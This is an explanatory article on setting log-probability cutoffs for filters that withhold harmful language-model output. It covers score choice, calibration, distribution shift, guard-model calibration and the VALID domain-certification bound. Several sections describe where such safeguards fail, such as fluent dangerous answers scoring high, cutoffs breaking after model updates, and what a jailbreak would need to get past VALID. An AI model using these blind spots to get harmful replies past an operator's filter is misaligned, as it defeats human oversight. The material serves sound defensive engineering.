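# Likelihood cutoffs for filtering harmful generated text: how to set them and when they transfer

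## What a likelihood filter is and what its cutoff promises

A likelihood filter releases or withholds a language model's output by comparing the text's log-probability with a fixed value, the cutoff. The user sees the text if it scores at or above the cutoff, and otherwise gets a refusal or some safe fallback. The model that writes the text is called the generating model, and the model whose probabilities supply the score is called the scoring model, though usually one model does both jobs. Operators choose the cutoff using a calibration set, a collection of outputs that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, to meet a target such as at most one request in ten ending with a harmful output.

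Hayakawa, Bott and Saggion (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification*, built a filter of this kind for systems that replace hard words with easier ones for readers with, for example, dyslexia or an intellectual disability. If a substitute scores too low, the system keeps the original word. The task is small enough to work through by hand with invented numbers.

### From token probabilities to a score

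A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the tokens so far, and the system picks one. Suppose a reading aid replaces "amicable" with "friendly", which takes three tokens: "friend" with probability 0.25, "ly" with probability 0.8, and an end-of-word marker with probability 0.5. The probability of the whole output is the product of these, 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10.

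Products of many small numbers get awkward quickly, so people take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −1.39, −0.22 and −0.69. Their sum is −2.30 and their average is −0.77. In symbols, for a request $x$ and an output $y$ of $L$ tokens,

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

and the average divides this by $L$. Log-probabilities are never positive, and closer to zero means more probable. Hayakawa and colleagues cut on the sum, including the end-of-word marker. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, used the average to look for faulty translations. The choice matters because each extra token can only push the sum down. Some papers also flip the sign and speak of negative log-likelihood, in which case low numbers mean high confidence and the rule runs the other way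 round.

A score of −2.30 means that the model had a 10% chance of writing exactly this word here, not that the word has a 10% chance of being harmless. A harmless word may score this low because it shares the probability with several good substitutes ("friendly", "warm", "peaceful"). Any link between score and harm has to be established from the labelled examples.

### Ten outputs and one cutoff

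Here are ten invented outputs of the reading aid, ordered by their summed log-probability. Four are harmful, which here means that the substitute changes the meaning of the sentence.

| Original word → substitute | Score | Label | Cutoff −4.7 | Cutoff −3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amicable → friendly | −2.3 | harmless | released | released |
| benign (of a tumour) → kind | −2.8 | harmful | released | released |
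| purchase → buy | −3.3 | harmless | released | withheld |
| commence → start | −3.9 | harmless | released | withheld |
| vessel → ship | −4.4 | harmless | released | withheld |
| sanction (a penalty) → permission | −5.0 | harmful | withheld | withheld |
| lucid → clear | −5.5 | harmless | withheld | withheld |
| arduous → tiring | −6.1 | harmless | withheld | withheld |
| chronic → severe | −6.6 | harmful | withheld | withheld |
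| abstain → obtain | −7.4 | harmful | withheld | withheld |

Start with the cutoff at −4.7. The filter releases five outputs, one of them harmful. Three quantities describe this result:

- Coverage is the fraction of requests for which the filter releases an output: 5 out of 10, or 50%.
- The overall harmful rate is the number of harmful outputs released, divided by all requests: 1 out of 10, or 10%.
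- The harmful share is the number of harmful outputs released, divided by all outputs released: 1 out of 5, or 20%.

Now suppose the operator raises the cutoff to −3.0. Coverage drops to 20%. The overall harmful rate stays at 10% because the "kind" tumour still gets through, but the harmful share rises to 50% because the stricter filter withholds three more good substitutes and no more bad ones. An operator who tracks only the overall rate sees no change, even though a replaced word that reaches a reader is now as likely to be harmful as not.

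The overall harmful rate is coverage times harmful share (0.5 × 0.2 in the first case, 0.2 × 0.5 in the second), so a low overall rate can come from a low harmful share or just from low coverage. A filter that releases nothing has an overall rate of zero. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, draw the same distinction for classifiers that may decline to answer. Their "selective risk" corresponds to the harmful share, with wrong answers in place of harmful outputs, and they recommend it for telling a patient how far to trust a diagnosis that the system has accepted. Their "generalized risk" corresponds to the overall rate and is the chance that any incoming case is both accepted and wrong.

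A target of "10%" is ambiguous unless the denominator is stated. Hayakawa and colleagues cap harmful substitutions at 10% of all instances, which is an overall rate. One of their weaker systems is a one-billion-parameter Llama model working in Japanese with five examples in its prompt. For this system, the cutoff that meets the cap leaves beneficial substitutions in only 4% of instances, so there can be up to ten harmful substitutions for every four beneficial ones.

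### Ranking and calibration

A filter's scores rank text well if harmful text tends to score lower than harmless text. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a random harmless output scores higher than a random harmful one. An AUC of 1.0 means a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a harmless and a harmful output, and the harmless one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.71.

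Calibration, in its general sense, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, measure it separately from ranking (which they call discrimination) for exactly this reason: a score can do well on one and badly on the other. For a filter the relevant sense is narrower. A cutoff is calibrated when it delivers its target rate on the outputs that the filter actually meets. An operator who sets −4.7 in the example is promising that about one request in ten will end in a harmful substitution. (Ten labels are far too few to back such a promise, and statistical bounds exist to work out how many would do.)

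A cutoff can fail even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose the operator installs an updated model, and every score in the table rises by exactly 2. "Friendly" now scores −0.3 and "obtain" scores −5.4. The order has not changed, so the AUC is still 0.71, but the old cutoff of −4.7 now releases nine outputs, three of them harmful. The overall harmful rate is 30%, three times what the operator promised, and checking the ranking would not have revealed the problem. If the scores had instead fallen by 2, only "friendly" would pass. That would be safe, but coverage would drop to 10% and the reading aid would hardly do anything. In both cases, an operator who knows about the shift can easily restore the original five outputs by moving the cutoff by 2 in the same direction.

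Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the set of accepted outputs unchanged at a given coverage. They conclude that such rescaling does little to improve a classifier that can abstain. Their argument assumes the cutoff moves to keep coverage fixed. A filter in use has a fixed cutoff, so the same rescaling can change how many outputs it accepts and how much harm it lets through. An order-preserving change can therefore ruin a cutoff even when it doesn't affect the quality of the score.

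Two scores that rank a real model's errors about equally well can still give cutoffs that differ in reliability. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that chose among listed options and abstained when a risk score was too high. Harm here means a wrong choice. One risk score used only the probability of the top option, and the other was a learned score that also used the margin over the runner-up and the number of options. On the small Qwen3-0.6B model, the two scores ranked errors almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.76. The same certification procedure set both cutoffs, with a target of at most 10% errors among the answers given. On unfamiliar data, the cutoff on the first score missed the target in 15 of 27 tests, and the cutoff on the second missed it in 5.

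Part of that gap arises because fewer inputs were answered under the second score (38%) than under the first (43%). Saeed and colleagues suggest that the rest arises because a top probability of 0.6 means something different with two options than with seventy-seven, so a single cutoff on it does not transfer across tasks. On the larger Qwen3-4B, the gap shrank to 5 against 3.

### The changes that matter

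A cutoff gives close to the intended abstention rate when the new outputs resemble the calibration set. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set a cutoff on one random half of its test data and checked it on the other half, and the achieved abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This is the easy case, and the result measures how often the system abstains, not how often it errs.

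A distribution shift is a difference between the calibration set and the outputs being filtered. Transfer means keeping the old cutoff after a shift, and recalibration means choosing it again with data from the new conditions. Six kinds of shift matter most. Several of the examples come from *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* by Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026). They tested models on multiple-choice questions and, like Saeed and colleagues, counted wrong answers as the harm.

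- A different model can put its scores on a different scale: Gemma-3-4B spreads its probability so thinly over the options that even its correct answers score low.
- A different prompt can do the same to a single model, and when Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, errors among released answers reached 20.3% under a cutoff meant to allow 10%.
- Language matters because the mistakes themselves differ, and in Japanese a small fine-tuned Llama model gave its grammatical errors higher scores, on average, than its changes of meaning.
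- New topics can produce confident mistakes: on two unfamiliar topic sets in the tests by Saeed and colleagues, 30–60% of the small model's most confident decisions were wrong.
- Difficulty can shift within a topic, and raising hard questions from a third to half of the mix made one of the cutoffs that Salem and colleagues tested miss its target in 47% of trials.
- The share of harmful text can rise by itself: the −4.7 cutoff lets through one harmful output in four, so if 80% of the raw outputs were harmful instead of 40%, the overall harmful rate would double to 20% with no change in how either kind of text scores.

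A cutoff can still work on data other than the data used to set it. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), cutoffs set on one benchmark of long factual answers kept errors broadly near their targets on another, most closely when the targets were strict. The two benchmarks were similar, which probably helped.

### What counts as harmful

Hayakawa and colleagues count a substitution as harmful if it is ungrammatical, changes the meaning, is harder than the original word, or makes no sense. Guerreiro and colleagues look for hallucinations, which are translations detached from their source, such as an English sentence about a hotel's location produced from a German one about ticket prices in Stockholm. They exclude mistranslated names, however serious the error, because these are still attempts to translate the source. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain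 Certification in LLMs*, count replies outside the intended subject as harmful, such as tax-fraud advice from a health chatbot. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counts answers to dangerous requests as harmful.

These are different enough that a result for one is weak evidence about another. A model whose output no longer follows the source sentence may well spread its probability over many continuations, so a low score is a plausible symptom. There is no such reason to expect a low score for a fluent, accurate answer to a dangerous question, because the model may assign high probability to every word.

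### Why people use the score at all

The main advantage of the score is that it takes almost no extra computation, because the generating model already computes token probabilities. Guerreiro and colleagues call it a by-product of generating a translation. One method they compare it with needs ten more translations of each sentence, to check whether they agree. Hobelsberger and colleagues also call the overhead "negligible", compared with five or ten extra runs for methods that compare repeated answers. *TRACE* (2026) lists sums, averages and minimums of token probabilities that all come from a single pass, so trying several scores also adds little computation.

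A likelihood filter also needs no second model, whereas the method of Emde and colleagues does. Their method compares the generating model's probability for a reply with that of a smaller model trained only on in-domain text, and rejects the reply when the ratio is too high. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, a separate model called Jev evaluates the reply when the request looks neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and the reply goes out only if Jev's probability of harm is below 0.5. Guard models, which are trained to judge whether text is safe, also require running a second model.

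On a phone, that extra run can take too long to be practical. Hayakawa and colleagues wanted their reading aid to work locally, because a request for simpler text may reveal a disability. They estimate that their one-billion-parameter model would take about 1.2 seconds per substitution on phone-like hardware. By the same arithmetic, its nine-billion-parameter teacher would take about ten seconds. The likelihood filter adds almost nothing to the 1.2 seconds, provided the software exposes the token probabilities.

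## Choosing the score to cut on

A language model produces a probability for each token it writes, but a filter needs a single number for the whole output. The main ways of computing that number filter out different outputs. In the table, $x$ is the request, $y$ is the output, $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. $L$ and $G$ are different models.

| Score | Formula | Withhold the output when the score is |
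|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | low |
| Average per token | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p_t$ | low |
| Least probable token | $\min_t \log p_t$ | low |
| Ratio between two models | $\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}$ | high |
| Verdict token | $\log P(\text{"unsafe"}\mid x,y)$ | high |

### Sums, averages and the worst token

The sum of the token log-probabilities has the clearest meaning because it is the log-probability of the whole output. It causes few problems when all outputs are about the same length, as with single-word substitutions. Four invented replies show what happens when lengths differ. A and B are harmless, while C and D each contain one wrong word that the model gave a low probability, such as the wrong drug in a sentence about dosage.

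| Reply | Token probabilities | Sum | Average | Least probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | 5 tokens at 0.75 | −1.44 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| B (harmless) | 50 tokens at 0.9 | −5.27 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| C (harmful) | 49 tokens at 0.9, one at 0.001 | −12.07 | −0.24 | −6.91 |
| D (harmful) | 4 tokens at 0.9, one at 0.02 | −4.33 | −0.87 | −3.91 |

The sum ranks harmless B below harmful D only because B is ten times as long, so any cutoff that releases B also releases D. The average fixes that, but it ranks harmful C above harmless A because 49 high-probability tokens dilute the effect of a word that had a one-in-a-thousand chance. Only scoring by the least probable token ranks both harmless replies above both harmful ones.

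This example favours the minimum, though. If the improbable word in C were a rare but correct surname, the score would still be −6.91 and the filter would withhold a good reply. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) raises the same concern about length-normalised scores, which one unusual word can also lower. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) offers a compromise, which is to average over the K least probable tokens so that no single token determines the score.

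Real models show both length effects. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) studied systems in which a small model hands a request to a larger one when its own score is too low. When a small FLAN-T5 model translated French into English, a cutoff on the sum mostly selected long translations for handover, while a cutoff on the average selected short ones. The average overcorrects partly because models assign higher probabilities to tokens later in a text. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that log-probability rises by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. A long text can therefore have a better average without being more reliable.

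Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found the same two opposite biases in Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school maths problems. Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts the score $s$ from the length, and then subtract it:

$$s'(y) = s(y) - (\alpha N + \beta).$$

An output then looks suspicious only if it scores low for its length. Fitting the line takes no labels, but subtracting it makes sense only if length carries no information about quality. This was roughly true for translation, where three automatic quality measures barely changed with length. On the maths problems, longer answers were wrong more often, probably because harder problems need more steps. For tasks like that, Vashurin and colleagues use labelled outputs to fit a second line that predicts quality from length, then add that part of the length effect back. *TokUR*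 (2025) similarly reports that, on three sets of maths problems, dividing the log-likelihood by length made it worse at detecting wrong solutions, and length alone was a competitive score.

An operator with a calibration set can check whether longer outputs are more often harmful. Correcting for length removes one known source of error, but likelihood is still not a measure of quality and often tracks it poorly.

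Gupta and colleagues found that the minimum caught translations with repeated phrases or strings of question marks, where a few tokens had very low probability. They also tried other quantiles, such as the value below which 80% of an output's token log-probabilities lie, but no single score did best on every task. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the sum and the minimum both did 13% worse than handing requests over at random, while the average did about 4% better. On questions in Swahili, the sum and the minimum beat random handover by 10% and 7%, and the average did 5% worse. The most consistent method that used only the small model's token probabilities was a small network trained to combine the sum, the average and several quantiles. A filter that used this method would need labelled examples to learn the score as well as to set the cutoff.

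### Which tokens to count

Much of an output may be boilerplate. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the model filled in a structured form, and four-fifths of its tokens were form syntax or a second, more detailed text field. The main score averages over only the answer's tokens. *Back to Basics* (2026), which deals with training models to reason, gives a more general reason to be selective. Only about 20% of token positions have much influence on how the reasoning continues. At the others, the top candidate often has a probability above 0.9, so an average over every position mostly measures the easy ones.

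Forcing a model to follow a format also distorts the probabilities. The software rules out forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the rest to add up to one. If the format permits only a closing bracket, the bracket gets probability 1 even if the model originally gave another token a higher probability. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* avoids this by feeding the finished text back through the model and using the unconstrained probabilities. The extra pass offsets some of the compute savings that make likelihood filters attractive.

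Published scores also come on different scales. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which tries to predict whether generated code works, uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This is the exponential of the average log-probability, so it ranks outputs in the same order. The arithmetic mean of the same probabilities is much less sensitive to a single unlikely token. The one-in-a-thousand word in reply C lowers the geometric mean from 0.90 to 0.79, but the arithmetic mean only from 0.90 to 0.88. Anyone who borrows a cutoff described as "average token probability" needs to know which mean was used.

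### The same text in different tokens

Most current models use a tokenizer that starts from single bytes and merges frequent pairs into longer tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that the tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but that many other token sequences spell the same text, and their number grows exponentially with the text's length. The model assigns each sequence its own probability, and strictly speaking, the probability of the text is the sum of these probabilities.

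*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from real models. For "tongueless", the tokenizer's standard split has about 47% of the word's probability and the more natural "tongue" + "less" has 52%, so their log-probabilities differ by only 0.09. For the odd word "Hypnopaturist", the standard split Hyp-nop-atu-rist has 0.04% and Hyp-no-patu-rist has 99.48%. That is a log-probability gap of 7.8, wider than the range of scores in the reading-aid example.

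Such cases are rare. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the full sum is intractable in general, but their estimates are almost always close to the probability of the standard split. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) found that ignoring the other splits changes the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, but by more for text with long, complex words. For a score of −4.7, a 0.5% change is about 0.02.

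The bigger risk is that the filter scores a different tokenization from the one the model generated. This can happen when the software passes on plain text and a later step tokenizes it again. Geh and colleagues found that models produce non-standard tokenizations more often as their output gets longer, largely in code and in languages other than English. Operators should therefore compute scores the same way when calibrating the cutoff and when applying it.

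Averages have an additional weakness, because the way a tokenizer splits the text also determines the number of tokens to divide by. In the earlier example, the output "friendly" had a total probability of 0.10 over three tokens, so its average log-probability was −0.77. If another tokenizer stored "friendly" as one token and the total stayed at 0.10, the output would have two tokens, including the end marker, and the average would be −1.15, while the sum would stay the same.

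### Comparing two models

A text can be improbable for reasons that have nothing to do with harm, such as rare names or sheer length. Comparing two models removes some of this, because these features tend to lower both probabilities. VALID, the method with which Emde and colleagues keep a chatbot on its subject, does this with a general model $L$ and a small in-domain guide model $G$, which never sees the user's request. The procedure is short:

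1. Sample a reply $y$ from $L$, given the request $x$.
2. Release it if $\log_2 \frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where $N$ is its length in tokens and $k$ is the cutoff.
3. Otherwise sample again, up to $T$ times in total, and then refuse.

Emde and colleagues use a made-up example to explain why the cutoff grows with length. Suppose $L$ gives every token a probability of 0.1, while $G$ gives 0.05 to each token of an in-domain reply and 0.01 to each token of an out-of-domain reply. The ratio of $L$ to $G$ per token is then 2 for in-domain replies and 10 for out-of-domain replies, or 1 and 3.32 as base-2 logarithms. A ten-token in-domain reply has a total log-ratio of 10, and a two-token out-of-domain reply has 6.6, so no fixed cutoff on the total can release the in-domain reply and reject the out-of-domain one. With $k=2$ per token, the rule classifies both kinds of reply correctly at any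 length.

The test also limits how likely any given text is to get out, whatever the user types. Take one text $y$ and one request $x$. If $y$ fails the test, VALID never returns it for that request. If $y$ passes, rearranging the test gives

$$L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y).$$

To return $y$ in a particular round, VALID has to reach that round, and $L$ has to sample $y$ in it. The chance of both is at most $L(y\mid x)$, and therefore at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. There are at most $T$ rounds, so adding them up gives the bound for the whole system $M$:

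$$M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y).$$

The request $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side because $G$ does not take it as input. The bound therefore holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

For a ten-token out-of-domain reply in the example, with $k=2$ and $T=1$, the bound is $2^{20}\times 0.01^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$. $L$ alone would generate this reply with probability $10^{-10}$. To get it past the filter, an attacker would need a prompt that makes $L$ about ten thousand times less likely to generate it, whereas a jailbreak normally tries to make such a reply more likely.

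Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, $L$ was Llama-3-8B and $G$ was a 184-million-parameter model trained from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. They used answers to general-knowledge questions as a proxy for forbidden text. With $k$ set to reject 10% of in-domain texts, the bound was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of out-of-domain texts in all three tests.

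Stricter guarantees reject more good answers. In the medical test, lowering the bound to $10^{-5}$ for every forbidden text in the test set required rejecting 15% of in-domain texts. Emde and colleagues also ran the medical benchmark PubMedQA, counting an item only if the model chose the right option and the filter accepted the reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a filter to 66.7% at $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $10^{-10}$. Resampling recovers some of the loss: going from one attempt to five roughly halved false rejections for $k$ above 2, while the bound grew only fivefold.

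Each of these tiny bounds applies to one given text, and an explanation of tax fraud can be worded in an enormous number of ways. If there were $10^{12}$ wordings, each with a bound of $10^{-10}$, the bounds would add up to 100, which guarantees nothing about a total probability that can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues say that summing over all forbidden texts is intractable, and they report the worst case in a finite test set instead. However, they also suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second, and can tolerate one response a year from such a test set, should aim for about $10^{-9}$. That is roughly $3\times10^{8}$ requests a year, so the suggested bound is tight enough for a single text, but for a test set of a thousand texts the guaranteed limit would be a thousand times looser. None of these figures is an overall harmful rate, so an operator with a target of 10% still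 has to measure that rate on labelled outputs.

Because the guide $G$ doesn't see the request, it gives "Once a year" the same score whether the user asked a tax chatbot how often to file returns, where the answer is fine, or "How often should I shower?", where it is bad. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide will often fail to distinguish sentences with similar wording and opposite meanings. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it probably won't stop the chatbot from recommending the wrong dose.

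### The probability of a verdict

The probability of a verdict token is a more direct measure of whether a reply is harmful. A model reads the request and the reply, and the score is the probability that it answers "unsafe". This score can flag even a fluent answer to a dangerous question.

An early content filter from OpenAI labelled text 0, 1 or 2, with 2 for unsafe. OpenAI's sample code kept a 2 only if its log-probability was at least −0.355, a probability of about 70%. Otherwise the code switched to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, a user reported that a harmless list of animals had received a 2 with a log-probability of −0.35437. That is a probability of 70.16% against a cutoff of 70.12%, so the label narrowly met the cutoff.

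The users then disagreed about which direction was unsafe. One said that only scores *below* −0.355 were a problem and that the list was "good to go". Others pointed to the sample code, worked out the probability, and correctly concluded that a score closer to zero means more confidence in the label "unsafe". Anyone who followed the first user's advice would have released the texts that the filter most confidently labeled unsafe. The mistake is understandable, since a low log-probability is the warning sign when the score is for the model's reply itself.

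The animal list also raises the question of whether 70% on the verdict token means a 70% chance of harm. The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group a model's judgments by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a guard model is 95% confident in each of 100 judgments and gets 80 right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

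In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured ECE for 13 guard models on seven public datasets. They counted a text as harmful if its dataset labeled it unsafe, toxic or against policy. The table shows seven of the models. Its ranking column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like the AUC, is higher when a model ranks unsafe texts above safe ones (100 is perfect).

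| Guard model | Ranking | Average ECE | Lowest ECE on one dataset | Highest ECE on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 87.7 | 11.9% | 2.5% | 21.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |
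| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4 | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% |

Qwen3Guard 8B had the best ranking of all 13 models, but its probabilities were less reliable than those of several weaker rankers. The variation across datasets matters even more for an operator. Every model in the table was well calibrated on at least one dataset and poorly calibrated on another. Granite Guardian's 65.4% comes from PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". A score of 0.7 corresponds to a very different chance of harm on such prompts than on ordinary ones, so the same cutoff won't work equally well on both.

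LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, had the lowest average error. It works with a likelihood ratio in place of a verdict token. The model sees the text once under the label "unsafe" and once under "safe", with some of the words hidden, and the score measures under which label it predicts the hidden words better:

$$s=\log P(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})-\log P(\text{text}\mid\text{safe}).$$

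When Lek and colleagues asked the same trained model for a plain verdict token instead, its average ranking score on five of the datasets dropped from 91.6 to 88.9. This suggests that using the ratio helps, although the training was also designed around it. Turning $s$ into a probability requires an assumption about how common unsafe text is. Lek and colleagues assume that half the text is unsafe, but the share in most real traffic is probably far lower.

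A simpler way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted the constant on random halves of its moderation data and tested it on the other halves. Calibration error fell from 36.8% to 11.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 12.5% to 3.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. For a two-way verdict, temperature scaling also keeps the order of the outputs, so it adds nothing when the cutoff is picked from labelled examples, though it helps someone who wants to read a score of 0.7 as a 70% probability.

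Some guard models produce scores that leave almost no room to choose a cutoff. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict with one that gives only the label. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the verdict probabilities were at zero or one, presumably because the written reasoning had already settled the answer. With false alarms limited to one per hundred harmless texts, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful texts it catches. The label-only guard's scores covered the whole range, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. An operator who expects to adjust the cutoff later should look at a histogram of the scores before choosing a guard.

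### Removing documents that make hate probable

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) used likelihood to clean training data. They wrote short "trigger phrases" expressing racist, jingoistic or otherwise hateful views, appended each phrase $t$ to the opening of a web document $d$, and computed $\log P(t\mid d)$ with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. A document that makes a hateful phrase probable is likely to express similar views, so here a *high* score leads to removal. After using a word blocklist to remove slurs and explicit content, they removed every document for which any phrase scored above −4.0. The resulting dataset was 3.7% smaller than the original 366 gigabytes.

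This design sidesteps much of the trouble with length. The scored tokens are those of the trigger phrase, which are the same for every document, so a long document is at no disadvantage. (Taking the highest score across phrases of different lengths may bring some of the problem back.)

Eleven people labelled a sample of the documents, counting identity-based hate speech, propaganda and misinformation as harmful. They labelled 9.43% of the documents that the method proposed to remove as harmful, compared with 0.66% of those it proposed to keep. The score is clearly informative, but 83% of the documents proposed for removal were harmless, and another 6% discussed or opposed hateful views. If the same percentages hold at the −4.0 cutoff, the filter removed only about a third of the harmful documents.

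This error pattern can still be acceptable when filtering training data, because losing a few percent of a huge collection does little harm. Models trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text, as rated by the automatic toxicity scorer Perspective API, but did slightly worse on two language benchmarks than models trained on everything. A filter on live replies with the same error pattern would block about nine acceptable answers for every harmful one.

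The choice of scoring model also mattered. Ngo and colleagues tried models of 128 and 355 million parameters to save computation, but these did not reliably find text related to the trigger phrases. Even with the large model, phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, possibly because so much of its training data was news articles.

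## Testing whether low likelihood marks harmful text

A cutoff lowers the harmful share of the replies users see only if the outputs below it are harmful more often than the outputs above it. Suppose 20% of a system's outputs are harmful and the score is unrelated to harm. Withholding the lower-scoring half cuts the harmful replies users see from 20% to 10% of all outputs, but 20% of the replies they see are still harmful, the same as if half the outputs had been withheld at random. If harmful text tends to score higher than harmless text, the filter does worse than random withholding.

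### The ranking test

An operator can check this with a few hundred labelled outputs:

1. Collect outputs from the generating model, under the prompts and sampling settings it will have in use, with no filter running.
2. Have people label each output as harmless or harmful, and note the type of harm.
3. For each type of harm, compute the AUC against the harmless outputs.
4. Sort all the outputs by score, divide them into bands of equal size, and plot the harmful rate in each band.

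Each type of harm needs its own AUC because a pooled AUC is the average over the types, weighted by how many examples of each the sample contains. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of invented translations, with an AUC of 0.85, and fluent answers to dangerous requests, with an AUC of 0.35. The pooled AUC is a mildly encouraging 0.60, even though the filter would catch many of the bad translations but remove harmless answers more readily than dangerous ones.

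The plot matters because the AUC is a single number and can't show where in the range the harm lies. Here are 1,000 invented outputs, 200 of them harmful:

| Score band (200 outputs each) | Harmful outputs | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80 | 40% |
| Second | 30 | 15% |
| Middle | 10 | 5% |
| Fourth | 20 | 10% |
| Highest | 60 | 30% |

Withholding the lowest-likelihood band lowers the harmful share of released text from 20% to 15%, even though the AUC is only about 0.56, close to chance. Withholding the second-lowest band as well leaves the share at 15%, and releasing only the highest band raises it to 30%. A filter with two cutoffs could release only the three middle bands, for a harmful share of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with 15% for a single cutoff at the same coverage.

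Small samples make both the AUC and the plot noisy. With 50 harmful and 200 harmless outputs, a measured AUC of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.51 to 0.69.

### The likelihood trap

The U shape in the table is invented, but people's ratings of the quality of generated text show a similar pattern. Low quality counts as harm only when harm means garbled, repetitive or irrelevant text, so these ratings provide little evidence about text that is fluent but dangerous.

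*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compares several decoding methods, which are rules for picking the next token. With each method, GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continued the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and nucleus sampling does the same after discarding the least probable tokens.

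They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so low perplexity means probable text. The table also gives the average log-probability.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Average log-probability | Passages ending in a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | −0.39 | 28.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.7% |
| Human authors | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.3% |
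| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | −2.57 | 0.4% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | −3.12 | 0.2% |

A cutoff at −2.8 would withhold a typical passage of the incoherent text that pure sampling produced and release typical human writing. It would also release the repetition loops, which score highest of all. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so a loop's average rises the longer it runs. They conjecture that human writing scores lower because people avoid stating the obvious.

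This comparison is between decoding methods, while a filter is usually applied to the output of only one. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how quality changes with likelihood. They used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to write continuations of exactly 30 tokens, picked 100 that covered a wide range of log-probabilities, and had 146 crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale. Average quality rose with the summed log-probability up to −58.09 and fell above that, a decline they call the "likelihood trap".

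In the examples, garbled text scored lowest and repetitive text scored highest. After an opening about a company's phone menu, a string of garbled names scored −229, a sensible continuation −86, and a continuation that repeated the opening −23. After an opening about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation scored −74 and a repetition −14.

The turning point of −1.94 per token is specific to these 30-token texts, and fewer than 0.5% of the samples scored above it. A filter on randomly sampled text would therefore rarely encounter text in the trap, but greedy decoding and beam search favour such text.

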